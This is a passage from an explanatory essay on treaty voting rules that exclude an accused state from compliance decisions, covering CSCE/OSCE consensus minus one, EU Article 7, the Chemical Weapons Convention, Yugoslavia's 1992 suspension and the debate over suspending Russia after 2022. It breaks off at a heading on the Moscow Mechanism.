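# Voting rules that exclude an accused state from compliance decisions

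## What does it mean to exclude an accused state from a compliance decision?

Many international agreements leave it to their parties to decide whether one of them has broken the rules. The parties meet as a council or conference, hear the accusation and decide on a response. If that body can act only when every party agrees, the accused state can block a finding against itself, however strong the evidence is.

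An exclusion rule lets the other members take a decision on a violation without the vote or consent of the accused state, the one whose compliance is in question. The best-known examples are European. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a security forum that became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995, used a rule called consensus minus one to suspend Yugoslavia in July 1992. In the European Union, a member state has no vote when the others judge under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union whether it has breached the Union's founding values. The EU has opened Article 7 cases against Poland and Hungary.

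### Judging one's own case

These rules reflect a principle much older than international organizations, *nemo judex in causa sua*, "no one is judge in his own case". The constitutional lawyer Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, traced it to the Justinian Codex, a compilation of Roman law, and found two separate reasons for it in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). The first is accuracy, since people presumably act for their own benefit and so are not fit to arbitrate their own disputes. The second is fairness. Hobbes argued that even if a party were fit to judge, equity would require admitting the opponent as a judge too. The fairness argument is awkward for exclusion rules, because consensus minus one and Article 7 both remove the accused state but let its accusers vote.

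The Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the League of Nations era, applied the principle to a political body in 1925. Britain and Turkey disagreed about the border between Turkey and Iraq, and the Court had to advise whether the League's Council, which normally needed unanimity, could fix that border without Turkey's consent. It answered yes, relying in part on the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit". In *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), Valentin Jeutner thought this absurd. Jeutner argued that the rule is meant to keep judges impartial in judicial proceedings, whereas the Council's members were political representatives dealing with a political dispute, and that if the rule governed politics, the votes of states affected by a measure could never count. Turkey withdrew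 from the process after the opinion, and the Council did not follow the Court's reasoning on later occasions, such as when Japan invaded China in 1931.

Jeutner's objection is stronger for borders than for violations. Deciding where a border should run is a political choice about the future, and so is deciding how to respond to a violation. But whether a state kept weapons it had promised to destroy is a question of fact and law, and a body that answers it is doing something close to judging, whoever its members are.

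Vermeule instead objects that the maxim is only a half-truth. Sometimes no impartial decision-maker exists, so whoever holds the power will be judging their own case. In other settings, impartiality is possible but would sacrifice too much expertise or independence. Vermeule's examples come from American public law (legislators who set their own salaries, for instance), but the description fits a treaty body well. Once the accused state has lost its vote, the states still voting include its rivals, customers and military allies. Giving the decision to outsiders also has a drawback. Steven Ratner, in Afronomicslaw's *Double Standards in UN Political Bodies* (2025), described a dilemma that international lawyers have long recognized: judges and expert committees are more likely to treat like cases alike, but they lack the power to enforce their rulings.

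Treaties between sovereign states often disregard the maxim, for understandable reasons. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to how the General Assembly works, many governments consider voting an inappropriate way for sovereign states to make decisions, because some of them must lose. The US Helsinki Commission's *The Consensus Rule* lists practical benefits of consensus, including that states have more incentive to take part when they can protect their key priorities, and that they cannot later deny having agreed. A decision also depends on the states that must carry it out. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, pointed out that an outcome under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons could be impossible to implement if the nuclear-weapon states rejected it, even if every other party supported it.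 The same difficulty arises with violations, because the accused state is usually the one that must open the site or dismantle the equipment, and outvoting it does not make it do so.

Requiring everyone's agreement can stall negotiations for years, though. Ebo and Prizeman noted that the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum that works by consensus, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

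### Ways of counting agreement

Consensus and unanimity are different procedures, though diplomats use the terms loosely. The OSCE defines consensus as the "absence of any objection expressed by a participating State". Under consensus, nobody votes, and a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent and record its reservations afterwards. Under unanimity, members vote, and a single vote against defeats the proposal. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, there is no consensus in the General Assembly if 192 states accept a text and one asks for a vote.

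A decision can be unanimous without being reached by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman described a 2018 conference on the illicit trade in small arms at which two states objected to paragraphs about ammunition. The conference voted on those paragraphs and then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none, although consensus had, strictly speaking, failed.

Consensus also depends on how the chair rules on objections. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty, and some delegations argued that overwhelming support amounted to consensus anyway. The conference president ruled that it did not, and supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts how Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, chairing the 2010 Cancún climate conference, overruled Bolivia's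 express objection and declared consensus, to applause. Bolivia had not been accused of any violation, but the effect resembled an unwritten exclusion rule. A chair would probably not treat China or the United States the same way, which is one reason to prefer a written rule.

A simple majority means more than half, but voting bodies differ in which members they count towards the total. In the EU's Council, where ministers of the member states vote, EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) defines it as a majority of all the Council's members, so 14 of 27 must vote in favour. The General Assembly counts only the states that vote yes or no. A qualified majority is a required share above one half, sometimes with a further condition. The General Assembly needs a two-thirds majority to suspend or expel a member. When some EU members do not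 take part in a Council vote, the usual qualified majority is 55% of the participating states, representing at least 65% of those states' population.

### Finding a violation and acting on it

A compliance case normally involves at least two decisions. Members decide whether a violation occurred at the finding stage, and what to do about it at the sanction stage. A treaty can give these decisions to different bodies with different voting rules, and it can exclude the accused state from one, both or neither.

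The Chemical Weapons Convention divides responsibility for compliance between two bodies. Under *Article VIII*, an Executive Council of 41 elected states considers suspected non-compliance, consults the state concerned and can ask it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the state does not, *Article XII* allows the Conference, in which all parties sit, to restrict or suspend that state's rights and privileges on the Council's recommendation. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this a "clear delineation" of responsibilities.

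Syria's case went through every step. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* follows it from April 2020, when investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that administers the Convention, reported on three chemical attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for those attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted to sanction it. In November 2023, the Conference also recommended that all parties prevent transfers to Syria of certain chemical precursors and manufacturing equipment (OPCW, 2023).

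Each additional stage gives states another chance to block a case. An ally of the accused state that finds the evidence too embarrassing to deny can concede the violation but oppose the penalty. This leaves a finding without a penalty, which may still be useful because governments can cite it when they act on their own.

### What the accused state loses

An exclusion rule in the narrow sense removes only the accused state's vote on the decision about itself. The state can keep its seat, its right to speak in its own defence and its vote on everything else. Existing rules show that the right to speak can be separated from the right to vote. When a group of EU members pursues a project without the rest, Article 330 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows every Council member to join the discussion, but only the participating states can vote.

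Losing the vote as a penalty is different because the loss extends beyond the state's own case. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that owes two full years of contributions has no vote in the organization unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond its control. Losing the seat is harsher, because a state that cannot attend can neither vote nor answer its accusers.

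None of these measures ends membership. Suspension removes some or all of a state's rights while its obligations continue; expulsion would end both. Article VIII rules out expulsion from the OPCW, which makes sense because a state outside the system owes it no declarations and admits no inspectors. EPDE's *In troubled waters* notes that the OSCE has no provision for suspending or expelling a participating state. Yugoslavia was nevertheless excluded from its meetings for years by consensus minus one.

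### How many states it takes to block

The effect of removing a vote is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that *m* states are eligible to vote and that a decision needs *r* votes in favour. If *k* states withhold their support, at most *m* − *k* votes remain, and the decision fails when *m* − *k* is smaller than *r*. The smallest number that can block is therefore

*k* = *m* − *r* + 1.

A group of that size is a blocking coalition.

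Suppose an agreement with ten parties requires a vote in favour from every eligible party to make a finding against a state. If the accused state, A, can vote, the formula gives a smallest blocking coalition of 10 − 10 + 1 = 1, so A can block the finding alone. If A is excluded, nine states are eligible and nine votes are needed, so the smallest blocking coalition is still one state (9 − 9 + 1 = 1). A can no longer block the finding, but under unanimity a single ally, B, still can. Using an ally's vote or objection to protect the accused state is called shielding.

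The example assumes that the number of votes required fell from ten to nine when A left the count, and this assumption matters under every voting rule. Before exclusion, A needs *m* − *r* allies to complete a blocking coalition. If the treaty removes A's vote but leaves *r* unchanged, the number of allies needed is (*m* − 1) − *r* + 1, which is again *m* − *r*. Exclusion then changes nothing, because a missing vote has the same effect as a vote against. A needs one more ally than before only if *r* also falls. A clause saying only that "the accused state shall not vote" is therefore not enough; the treaty must also leave that state out of the total from which it calculates the majority.

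Abstentions and absences also complicate the count, because treaties differ on whether they have the same effect as votes against. In the OPCW's Executive Council, a decision of substance needs two thirds of all 41 members, which is 28 votes. Fourteen states can therefore block it by voting no, abstaining or being absent. The Conference needs two thirds of the members "present and voting", which excludes members that abstain or are absent.

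The 2021 decision on Syria depended on that phrase. The Trench gives the result as 87 in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions, in an organization of 193 members. Of the states that voted yes or no, 85% were in favour. If abstentions had counted, support would have been 64% and the proposal would have failed. Under the actual rule, blocking it required 44 votes against, so 29 of the 34 abstaining states would have had to side openly with Syria by voting no.

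Unanimity rules can also allow for abstention. In the EU's Council, an abstention does not block an act that requires unanimity. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets a limit for foreign policy. A member that abstains can make a formal declaration that frees it from applying the decision, but the decision is not adopted if the members doing so make up at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the Union's population. Where ordinary abstention does not block a decision, state B in the ten-party example must vote no to protect A.

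Excluding an accused state may have some value because its allies must then object in their own names. Ebo and Prizeman observed that consensus allows states to "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, so that opposition looks isolated even when a wider group shares it. If an accused state can block its own case, its allies can hide behind it in this way and never have to reveal how far they would go to protect it. Once it is excluded, allies who object may face the pressure that the UN's guide describes, which grows on the last holdouts as other delegations come to agree. Some governments will not object openly on behalf of a state that has plainly broken its word. Others will do so without much discomfort, particularly if they expect to need the same favour later.

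## How was Yugoslavia excluded from CSCE decisions in 1992?

The CSCE adopted consensus minus one because Yugoslavia was blocking its efforts to address the Yugoslav war. Fighting began in June 1991, when Slovenia and Croatia, two of the country's six republics, declared independence. Between meetings of the foreign ministers, a Committee of Senior Officials handled the CSCE's business. Every participating state, including Yugoslavia, had diplomats on the Committee, which could adopt nothing without consensus. *The Helsinki Process during the CSCE Chairmanship of the Czech and Slovak* (Augustín, 2023), which draws on the OSCE's Prague archives and an interview with a former Czechoslovak delegate, found that the Yugoslav delegation had long held up documents in the Committee.

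The foreign ministers took up the problem when they met in Prague on 30 and 31 January 1992. Czechoslovakia was taking over the chair, and its president, Václav Havel, proposed turning CSCE commitments from political promises into legal obligations, with sanctions for states that broke them. The ministers settled for one paragraph. They acted by consensus, so Yugoslavia must have let the paragraph through, though it is unclear why, since it was the obvious target.

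### The wording of the rule

The rule is paragraph 16 of the Prague Document, in the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992). In cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations of relevant CSCE commitments", the foreign ministers or the Committee may take "appropriate action", "if necessary in the absence of the consent of the State concerned". This action is limited to declarations and other political steps, which must apply outside that state's territory.

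A violation has to be clear, gross and uncorrected. It is hardly clear if the facts are in serious dispute, and a minor lapse is not gross. "Uncorrected" suggests that the state must have had a chance to stop and put matters right. But the document doesn't define these words or name a court or expert panel to apply them. The same diplomats decide both whether the violations are bad enough and what to do about them, in a single decision. The accused state's consent is presumably unnecessary for either part, because otherwise it could block action by insisting that its violations were not clear.

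The word "relevant" is also vague. Paragraph 16 comes under the heading "Safeguarding human rights, democracy and the rule of law", so it may cover only commitments on those subjects, and not the CSCE states' promises to respect one another's borders and not to use force against one another. This narrow reading would not have helped Yugoslavia much, since the war in Bosnia involved both kinds of commitment.

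The paragraph refers to "the State concerned" in the singular and waives only the need for that one state's consent. The CSCE had grown from 35 members in mid-1991 to 52 a year later (Weller 1992, *The International Response to the Dissolution of the Socialist Federal Republic*), and any of the 51 members other than Yugoslavia could still block a decision by objecting. The paragraph does not mention the accused state's seat or its right to speak, an omission that became important in July.

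Under paragraph 16, the CSCE could condemn a government or refuse to meet it, but could not send even an observer into its territory without its consent. This territorial limit probably made the rule easier to accept. Augustín describes parallel negotiations on CSCE peacekeeping in which Russia and other former Soviet republics, ten of which had joined the CSCE at the Prague meeting, worried about interference in states' internal affairs.

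The ministers left the details of applying the rule to a follow-up meeting, which opened in Helsinki on 24 March. That meeting was still going on when the Committee first used the rule.

### The decision of 12 May

By April the war had reached Bosnia-Herzegovina, another of the six republics, which the European Community recognized as independent that month. On 27 April Serbia and Montenegro, the only republics left, proclaimed a new Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and claimed the old state's place in international organizations. Delegates in Helsinki argued about Bosnia for weeks. The papers Weller lists include a memorandum from Hungary and Austria on 10 April, one from Yugoslavia two days later, and American and Romanian statements on 6 May.

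On 12 May the Committee issued a declaration condemning those responsible for the violence in Bosnia and Belgrade's lack of resolve in ending it. The operative sentence, quoted in Perry's *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (1998), repeats the words "clear, gross and uncorrected" and allows the CSCE, until 30 June, to act on "matters relating to the crisis" without the Yugoslav delegation's consent.

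Perry calls this an initial suspension, but Yugoslavia kept its seat, and its consent was still required on every other subject. This was an exclusion rule in the narrow sense, except that the Committee stopped requiring Yugoslavia's consent on a whole subject for seven weeks, so the other states did not have to establish a new violation before each decision.

The Yugoslav foreign ministry objected the same day, and its chargé d'affaires in New York had the text circulated at the UN. The statement, reproduced in *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (Djoric, 1992), complained that other states were turning the CSCE from a forum for dialogue into one "for accusations and punishment". It said that consensus had been a basic principle of the CSCE from the outset, and that applying it absolutely distinguished the CSCE from other institutions. The ministry found it particularly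 painful that this should happen in Helsinki, where the participants had chosen Belgrade to host their first follow-up meeting when they signed the CSCE's founding document in 1975.

These complaints are about the rule itself. The ministry largely conceded that the Committee had applied it correctly, acknowledging that the decision complied with the Prague Document and that Yugoslavia could not prevent it under paragraph 16. Yugoslavia had accepted the exception in January, so it had few legal grounds to object in May.

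### Why no friendly government objected

The same statement is the best evidence of what happened in the negotiations. In it, the ministry called the decision a compromise, reached after "long and arduous negotiations" about Yugoslavia's future status and continued membership. The ministry said it was important that "exclusivity has not prevailed", apparently meaning exclusion, and thanked those who had tried to prevent it. Evidently, some governments had wanted Yugoslavia out altogether in May, others had resisted, and the two sides had agreed to temporarily stop requiring its consent on one subject.

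The ministry did not name its friends. Russia was probably one of them, but its position in the CSCE in 1992 has to be inferred. Perry noted that the official record seldom shows what individual governments wanted, because the organization publishes its main statements as a consensus. By 1998, Russia and other traditional allies of Yugoslavia generally favoured reinstating it.

Russia's conduct elsewhere in 1992 suggests that it looked for milder forms of exclusion without opposing exclusion outright. When Yugoslavia faced expulsion from the UN, its prime minister, Milan Panić, proposed a fresh application for membership to remove the threat. According to The Independent, Panić said that the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, supported the idea. In December Kozyrev gave CSCE ministers a speech demanding an end to all UN sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro, then disowned it in a second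 speech. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), he described the demands as a fairly accurate compilation of what Russia's opposition wanted.

Russia had also let harsher measures pass. Weller records that the UN Security Council adopted sanctions on 30 May, and Russia did not use its veto. After that, an objection in Helsinki would have spared Yugoslavia very little. This reasoning cannot explain the decision of 12 May, which came before the sanctions. The compromise probably can, because Yugoslavia's friends had kept it in the meetings and obtained an expiry date.

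### Suspension in July

The May measure expired on 30 June while the war continued. The Committee then decided that no representative of Yugoslavia could attend the summit of heads of state and government in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July, or any later CSCE meeting. It was to review the decision by 13 October.

Accounts date the suspension between 7 and 12 July, and 8 July has the best support. The OSCE (2000) gives that date in a timeline of its dealings with Yugoslavia, as do Valls, in *Admission to and suspension from the CSCE/OSCE*, and Simic, in *The OSCE and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, an article in the OSCE's yearbook for 1997. Simic also cites a Yugoslav foreign ministry statement about the decision dated 8 July, so the decision cannot have been made later. Perry gives 10 July in the main text and 12 July in a note, but a decision that kept Yugoslavia out of a summit must have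 come before the summit opened. The 10 July date probably refers to the summit's confirmation of the suspension, which Augustín places in a plenary meeting that day. The evidence for 7 July is stronger than for Perry's dates. The OSCE's *Journal No. 2 of the 15th CSO Meeting, Prague* refers to Committee decisions of 7 July on Bosnia and the rest of the former Yugoslavia, and according to documents that Simic cites, the Committee's meeting ended that day. The one-day difference may come from a session that ran past midnight, or from separate decisions on the war and on Yugoslavia's seat.

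### Did the rule allow suspension?

Simic reports that the Yugoslav government and some European diplomats and security experts objected to the decision. They said it had no legal or political foundation because the CSCE had no provision for suspension. They also argued that the CSCE would do better to gather all its participants and try to influence them.

The text can support the suspension, because "appropriate action" is a broad phrase and excluding a delegation from a conference in Helsinki is a political step that takes effect outside the delegation's own country. The summit declaration in the CSCE's *Helsinki Document 1992* (1992) made adherence to CSCE commitments the basis for participation, although the leaders adopted it after the Committee had acted.

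But paragraph 16 is a rule for deciding on action without a state's consent. Suspension took away Yugoslavia's right to attend, speak and take part in decisions on subjects unconnected with Bosnia. A government reading the paragraph in January could reasonably have expected to keep its place in arms control talks even if the other states acted against it without its consent. The paragraph's mention of declarations, the mildest kind of action, supports this reading.

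The wording is probably just broad enough to cover the suspension. No court could settle the matter, and in practice the suspension stood because 51 governments let it stand. Treaty drafters who want to allow suspension, or rule it out, would do better to say so, since CSCE governments took only eight weeks to extend the power to decide without a state into a power to meet without it.

### Eight years outside

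Perry describes the halfway status that resulted from the suspension. Yugoslavia could not attend meetings or join debates, but it still received every OSCE document, kept its mail pigeonhole and could circulate papers to other delegations. The OSCE still expected it to honour its commitments and pay its dues, which were 0.55% of the budget from 1993. Yugoslavia last paid in 1994 and owed about 13.3 million Austrian schillings by August 1998. Having already suspended it, the OSCE had no means of collecting the debt.

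The October review did not end the suspension. Perry lists decisions to maintain it in September, November and December 1992 and in August 1993. If these needed consensus, as CSCE decisions normally did, Russia could have objected each time but did not.

Sources describe the suspension's original time limit differently. According to Valls, the suspension was to apply until 13 October, so one friendly government could have let it lapse by refusing to renew it. The OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* gives that date only as the deadline for a review, in which case the suspension would continue until everyone agreed to lift it. Whatever the Committee intended, the suspension came to work in the second way. Perry lists no renewal after August 1993, yet Yugoslavia stayed out for another seven years. The consensus rule that had protected Yugoslavia until 1992 now helped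 to keep it out. Simic reported the view in Belgrade that any full member could easily block Yugoslavia's return, and that Albania and the other former Yugoslav republics would probably want to.

States also disputed who was entitled to Yugoslavia's seat. Belgrade claimed to continue the old Yugoslavia's membership, but the other successor states had applied as new members and thought Serbia and Montenegro should do the same. Some governments therefore had a reason to keep the seat empty that was unrelated to violations and would have remained even if Belgrade's conduct had improved.

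### The missions and the 1998 talks

The most concrete harm from the suspension was probably the loss of the CSCE's observers inside Yugoslavia. In August 1992, a month after suspending Yugoslavia, the Committee set up missions in Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina, three regions with large minorities. Their tasks included collecting information on human rights violations and helping to resolve them. The CSCE could not use paragraph 16 to place observers there without permission, so it had to negotiate, and the Yugoslav government signed a memorandum of understanding on 28 October.

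Belgrade renewed the arrangement once but refused to renew it again, and the observers left in July 1993. Simic attributes the refusal to the continuing suspension. The sequence suggests that the government had expected something in return for its cooperation and stopped cooperating when it received nothing. The CSCE had already used its main sanction, suspension, in July 1992. The only further inducement it could offer was readmission, which required unanimous agreement.

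Sweden, which then held the chair, exchanged letters with Belgrade that summer and made the return of the missions the basic condition for readmission. The two sides were still arguing about this condition in 1998, when fighting in Kosovo had made the absence of observers much more serious. An OSCE team visited Yugoslavia from 14 to 22 July, and the sides met again in Warsaw on 4 August. Perry calls the result a "chicken and egg" problem. The OSCE insisted that the missions return first and said that even this might not be enough. Yugoslavia replied that other countries with OSCE missions were participating states, so it would admit observers once it was readmitted.

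In Warsaw the Yugoslav delegation proposed doing both at once, citing a June agreement between President Slobodan Milošević and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. The OSCE refused. It also wanted Yugoslavia to accept a mission by its envoy, the former Spanish prime minister Felipe González, and to apply through the normal procedure, which would have meant giving up the claim to the old seat. A same-day exchange is a common solution to this kind of problem because neither side has to act first and trust the other to follow. The OSCE may have had good reason to distrust Milošević, but its extra conditions also made it hard to predict what Yugoslavia would have to do to be readmitted.

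Observers eventually returned under an agreement that Milošević and the American envoy Richard Holbrooke reached in October 1998. It provided for the OSCE to send 2,000 unarmed verifiers to Kosovo but did not address Yugoslavia's suspension.

### The case for and against suspension

Perry, writing during these talks, set out the arguments circulating among OSCE governments. Supporters of the suspension said that Yugoslavia was still violating OSCE principles, most recently in Kosovo, and that readmitting it unreformed would signal to every other state that the commitments did not matter much. They also worried that if Yugoslavia were reinstated, decisions would again need its consent, which it might withhold to obstruct OSCE work in the region.

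Opponents of the exclusion said that the OSCE could influence Belgrade only by putting its criticism to someone who represented Belgrade. Yugoslavia had joined voluntarily and wanted to come back, which gave the OSCE some influence that it was not using.

Some saw merit in leaving the suspension as it was. A formal debate might end without consensus and expose a split, which would weaken the OSCE in later talks with Belgrade. Perry took this argument seriously, and it may explain why the suspension lasted so long without a new decision. But the argument is about keeping the other members united, and it would apply equally to a suspension that was doing harm.

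Perry concluded that the suspension had achieved little, "other than possibly establishing the OSCE's moral high ground". In Perry's view, Belgrade had not changed its behaviour significantly, and statements condemning its actions in Kosovo amounted to telling people what they already believed. That seems a fair assessment of Belgrade's conduct, but it is harder to say how much of the failure was due to the suspension itself, because UN sanctions, the Bosnian war and the 1995 peace settlement also affected Yugoslavia's choices. The suspension was also a mild penalty. Perry found that it had no direct effect on Yugoslavia's standing in other organizations, so Belgrade had limited reason to concede much to end it.

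Perry recommended letting Yugoslavia apply as a new member. If it then obstructed decisions, the other states could use consensus minus one, but only on matters concerning the region. This proposal addresses the supporters' practical worry about obstruction, and it is very close to the arrangement of 12 May 1992, which the CSCE used for seven weeks before replacing it with full suspension. It is impossible to know whether that arrangement would have worked better over eight years, but it would have let the other governments criticise Belgrade directly.

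### Readmission

Yugoslavia returned only after Milošević lost power in the autumn of 2000. On 10 November, the Permanent Council admitted it as the OSCE's 55th participating state, and its foreign minister, Goran Svilanović, took the seat that had been empty for eight years (OSCE, 2000). Officials replaced the flag of the old socialist federation with that of the new one. An OSCE web page dates the admission to 7 November, but the OSCE's press release is the better source because it was issued on the day of the ceremony. Later that month, Yugoslavia's president signed the organization's key documents in Vienna, and in January 2001 the OSCE opened a new mission in the country (OSCE, 2011).

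The new government accepted the terms that Milošević's government had refused, including joining as a new member. This ended the dispute within about six weeks of the political change, after years of failed negotiation. The OSCE's representative at the ceremony credited the "democratic changes" in Yugoslavia with making this possible, but nothing suggests that the suspension caused them.

### How much one case can show

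The OSCE says consensus minus one has been used only once, in July 1992. But Augustín dates the first use to 12 May, and Simic also counts a declaration of 20 May and the admission of Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia earlier that year. The admissions are poor examples, because admitting a state is not a response to a violation. All of these decisions concerned the same crisis and the same accused state.

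The Yugoslav case was unusually favourable for the rule. The ministers wrote paragraph 16 with the Yugoslav crisis in mind, so its success in May was hardly an independent test. The accused state was breaking up, its right to the seat was in doubt, and its most powerful ally was trying to stay on good terms with the West. The case shows that a blocked forum can issue declarations and take diplomatic steps once it no longer needs the accused state's consent. It gives much less reason to expect the same result where an ally is prepared to object. The OSCE's members have not used the rule since, even against Russia.

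Even without Yugoslavia, one state's objection could still block a decision. When CSCE leaders met in Budapest in December 1994, Yugoslavia had been absent for more than two years and could not block anything, but the leaders still failed to agree on a statement about Bosnia. *Russia Prevents Summit Accord*, a story in The Moscow Times, attributed the failure to Russia.

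## Why has consensus minus one not been used against Russia?

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The OSCE's chair, the Polish foreign minister Zbigniew Rau, and its secretary general, Helga Schmid, condemned it that day as a "gross breach" of international law and of Russia's commitments, in a statement quoted in Crisis Group's *Seven Priorities for Preserving the OSCE in a Time of War* (2022). Few cases seem to fit the "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of paragraph 16 better, and the war was still going on in December 2026. Yet the other participating states have not suspended Russia or taken any other decision on it under consensus minus one.

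### One ally is enough

The OSCE has 57 participating states. If Russia is excluded from a decision, any one of the other 56 can still block it. Russia therefore needed only one ally to prevent a decision against it, and it had Belarus, which supported the invasion.

Western diplomats in Vienna considered using the rule in early March 2022, when Russia was blocking every decision on Ukraine in the Permanent Council, the OSCE body that meets weekly to run the organization. Crisis Group judged that the rule would not have helped them much, because Belarus and Russia's other close supporters could have kept blocking decisions. Kolarz (2022), in *The OSCE and the War in Ukraine*, reached the same conclusion and considered whether states could stretch the rule to exclude Belarus as well. Kolarz thought that trying this would risk vetoes from the Central Asian republics or others.

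States other than Belarus might also have blocked a decision against Russia. Liechtenstein (2022), in *Ukraine calls for suspending Russia from the OSCE*, listed Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan as likely opponents of expulsion because all four belonged to a Russian-led military alliance. Friesendorf and Wolff (2022), in *Options for dealing with Russia in the OSCE*, were more cautious, naming Belarus "above all" and treating Armenia and Tajikistan as possible blockers, because Armenia relied on Russia to hold back Azerbaijan and Tajikistan had a Russian base on its territory. Neither reason implies approval of the war. Both governments might well have preferred to say nothing, which they could do as long as Belarus was willing to object.

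Yugoslavia in 1992 had no ally like this. Friesendorf and Wolff pointed out that it was also much less powerful than Russia, so its friends had less to gain by protecting it and less to fear if they didn't.

### Ukraine's case for suspension

In March 2022, Poland's prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, called for Russia's exclusion from all international organizations. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called for its exclusion from the OSCE specifically, making his fullest case at the OSCE's annual security conference that June. He argued that Russia had violated all ten principles of the Helsinki Final Act, the CSCE's founding document, and had done nothing for European security "except ruin it". He cited the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organization that had expelled Russia in March.

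Kuleba also made the practical argument that Russia was using its place in the OSCE to disable the organization. By the end of June, Russia had ended both OSCE field operations in Ukraine by refusing to extend their mandates, and it was holding up the annual budget. If suspended, Russia could not have done this, although Belarus could have done it on Russia's behalf.

Even Friesendorf and Wolff, who opposed suspending Russia, acknowledged that any decision the other states took jointly with Russia risked legitimizing the war at the expense of Ukraine's sovereignty.

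Kuleba answered the objection that the OSCE had no workable way to suspend Russia by saying that states should create one: "Set up a procedure and get them out." According to a diplomat who spoke to Liechtenstein, Ukraine mainly wanted to start a discussion about a new mechanism, so that a single state could not take the organization hostage in future. But other diplomats replied that a new procedure would also need consensus, and that Russia and its allies would probably veto it.

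### Two obstacles

In late 2023 Bujar Osmani, North Macedonia's foreign minister and the OSCE's chairman that year, said that discussions about excluding Russia were exhausted, "at least for now". Ukrainska Pravda's *OSCE chairman-in-office* (2023) summarized the two obstacles he gave. The legal obstacle was that 56 of the 57 states would have to agree. The political obstacle was that some members regarded the OSCE as a forum for countries with differing views and wanted to keep it that way.

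Osmani's political obstacle is a reluctance to lose contact with Russia, not a wish to shield it. The Western diplomats who opposed suspension generally condemned the invasion but thought that losing contact would be worse than continuing to sit with Russia. Several of them told Liechtenstein in June 2022 that there was little support for expulsion. Most states apparently still preferred to keep a platform for dialogue with Russia, even if the organization had to shrink considerably. Many diplomats in Vienna told Crisis Group the same that October, and Crisis Group agreed.

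It is difficult to tell how strong the political obstacle would have been on its own. Because everyone expected Belarus to object, a Western government's position made no practical difference. Governments that favoured suspension had little reason to campaign for it, and those that disliked the idea never had to vote against Ukraine. Ebo and Prizeman's point that states can hide behind a lone objector seems to apply to Russia's critics as well as its friends.

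OSCE practice makes it easier for states to hide that they are shielding another state. According to the Helsinki Commission, the chair can shelve an important decision as soon as one state threatens to deny consensus, without formally putting the text to the members. States usually make even formal objections behind closed doors. The effort to suspend Russia lost momentum before Belarus had to object in its own name. In 2019, the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from the participating states, recommended that the Permanent Council open its meetings to the public. That reform would have done more than consensus minus one did to expose states that shield others.

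### The case against suspending Russia

Friesendorf and Wolff, two scholars of European security, published the fullest argument against suspending Russia in May 2022. They thought an attempt to suspend it would probably fail, and that a successful attempt would be worse than a failed one.

Even if the other states had managed to suspend Russia, each of its allies could still have blocked the budget, the choice of chair and the mandates of field missions. Suspension would therefore not have restored the OSCE's ability to make decisions. If Russia had responded by leaving, its allies would probably have followed, and states that disliked the OSCE's work on democracy, such as Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan, might have left too. Friesendorf and Wolff feared that this would leave a "rump OSCE", which would also have little to do in the Western Balkans if Serbia sided with Russia.

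They also thought the forum was worth keeping because its meetings let 57 governments hear each other's positions. They believed this information could help prevent a misunderstanding from escalating into nuclear war, though they did not claim that the meetings built trust and described diplomats "ritualistically" presenting opposed positions. Kolarz added that exclusion would harm the monitoring of human rights inside Russia, which had just lost the Council of Europe's oversight.

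They also argued that consensus minus one was a product of the early 1990s that had soon lost its force, and noted that the OSCE's 2006 Rules of Procedure emphasize consensus. In their view, if Western states used the old exception, Russia could accuse them of destroying the organization by breaking its central principle.

This is a sound political prediction but a weaker legal argument. The OSCE's Rules require consensus, but the relevant paragraph, which the Hamburg research institute IFSH reprinted, applies "without prejudice" to earlier CSCE and OSCE documents listed in an annex. The Rules therefore left room for older exceptions, and Osmani, Kolarz and the diplomats in Vienna all treated consensus minus one as still available.

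Friesendorf and Wolff recommended minimal cooperation instead. Consensus requires only that no state object, so Ukraine and its supporters could let a budget pass that Russia also accepted, without having to vote alongside Russia. The Rules allow a silence procedure, in which a text passes if no state objects before a deadline. Delegations could still walk out when Russian diplomats spoke and attach their own statements to joint decisions.

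The strongest argument against suspending Russia is that Belarus could still have blocked everything Russia had been blocking. Supporters of suspension had no good reply to this. The value of the meetings is harder to judge, because no one can tell whether dialogue has prevented a war. Friesendorf and Wolff underestimated how long the OSCE could manage without a budget. They expected its emergency funding to work only until the end of 2022, but it lasted until March 2026.

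### The Moscow Mechanism

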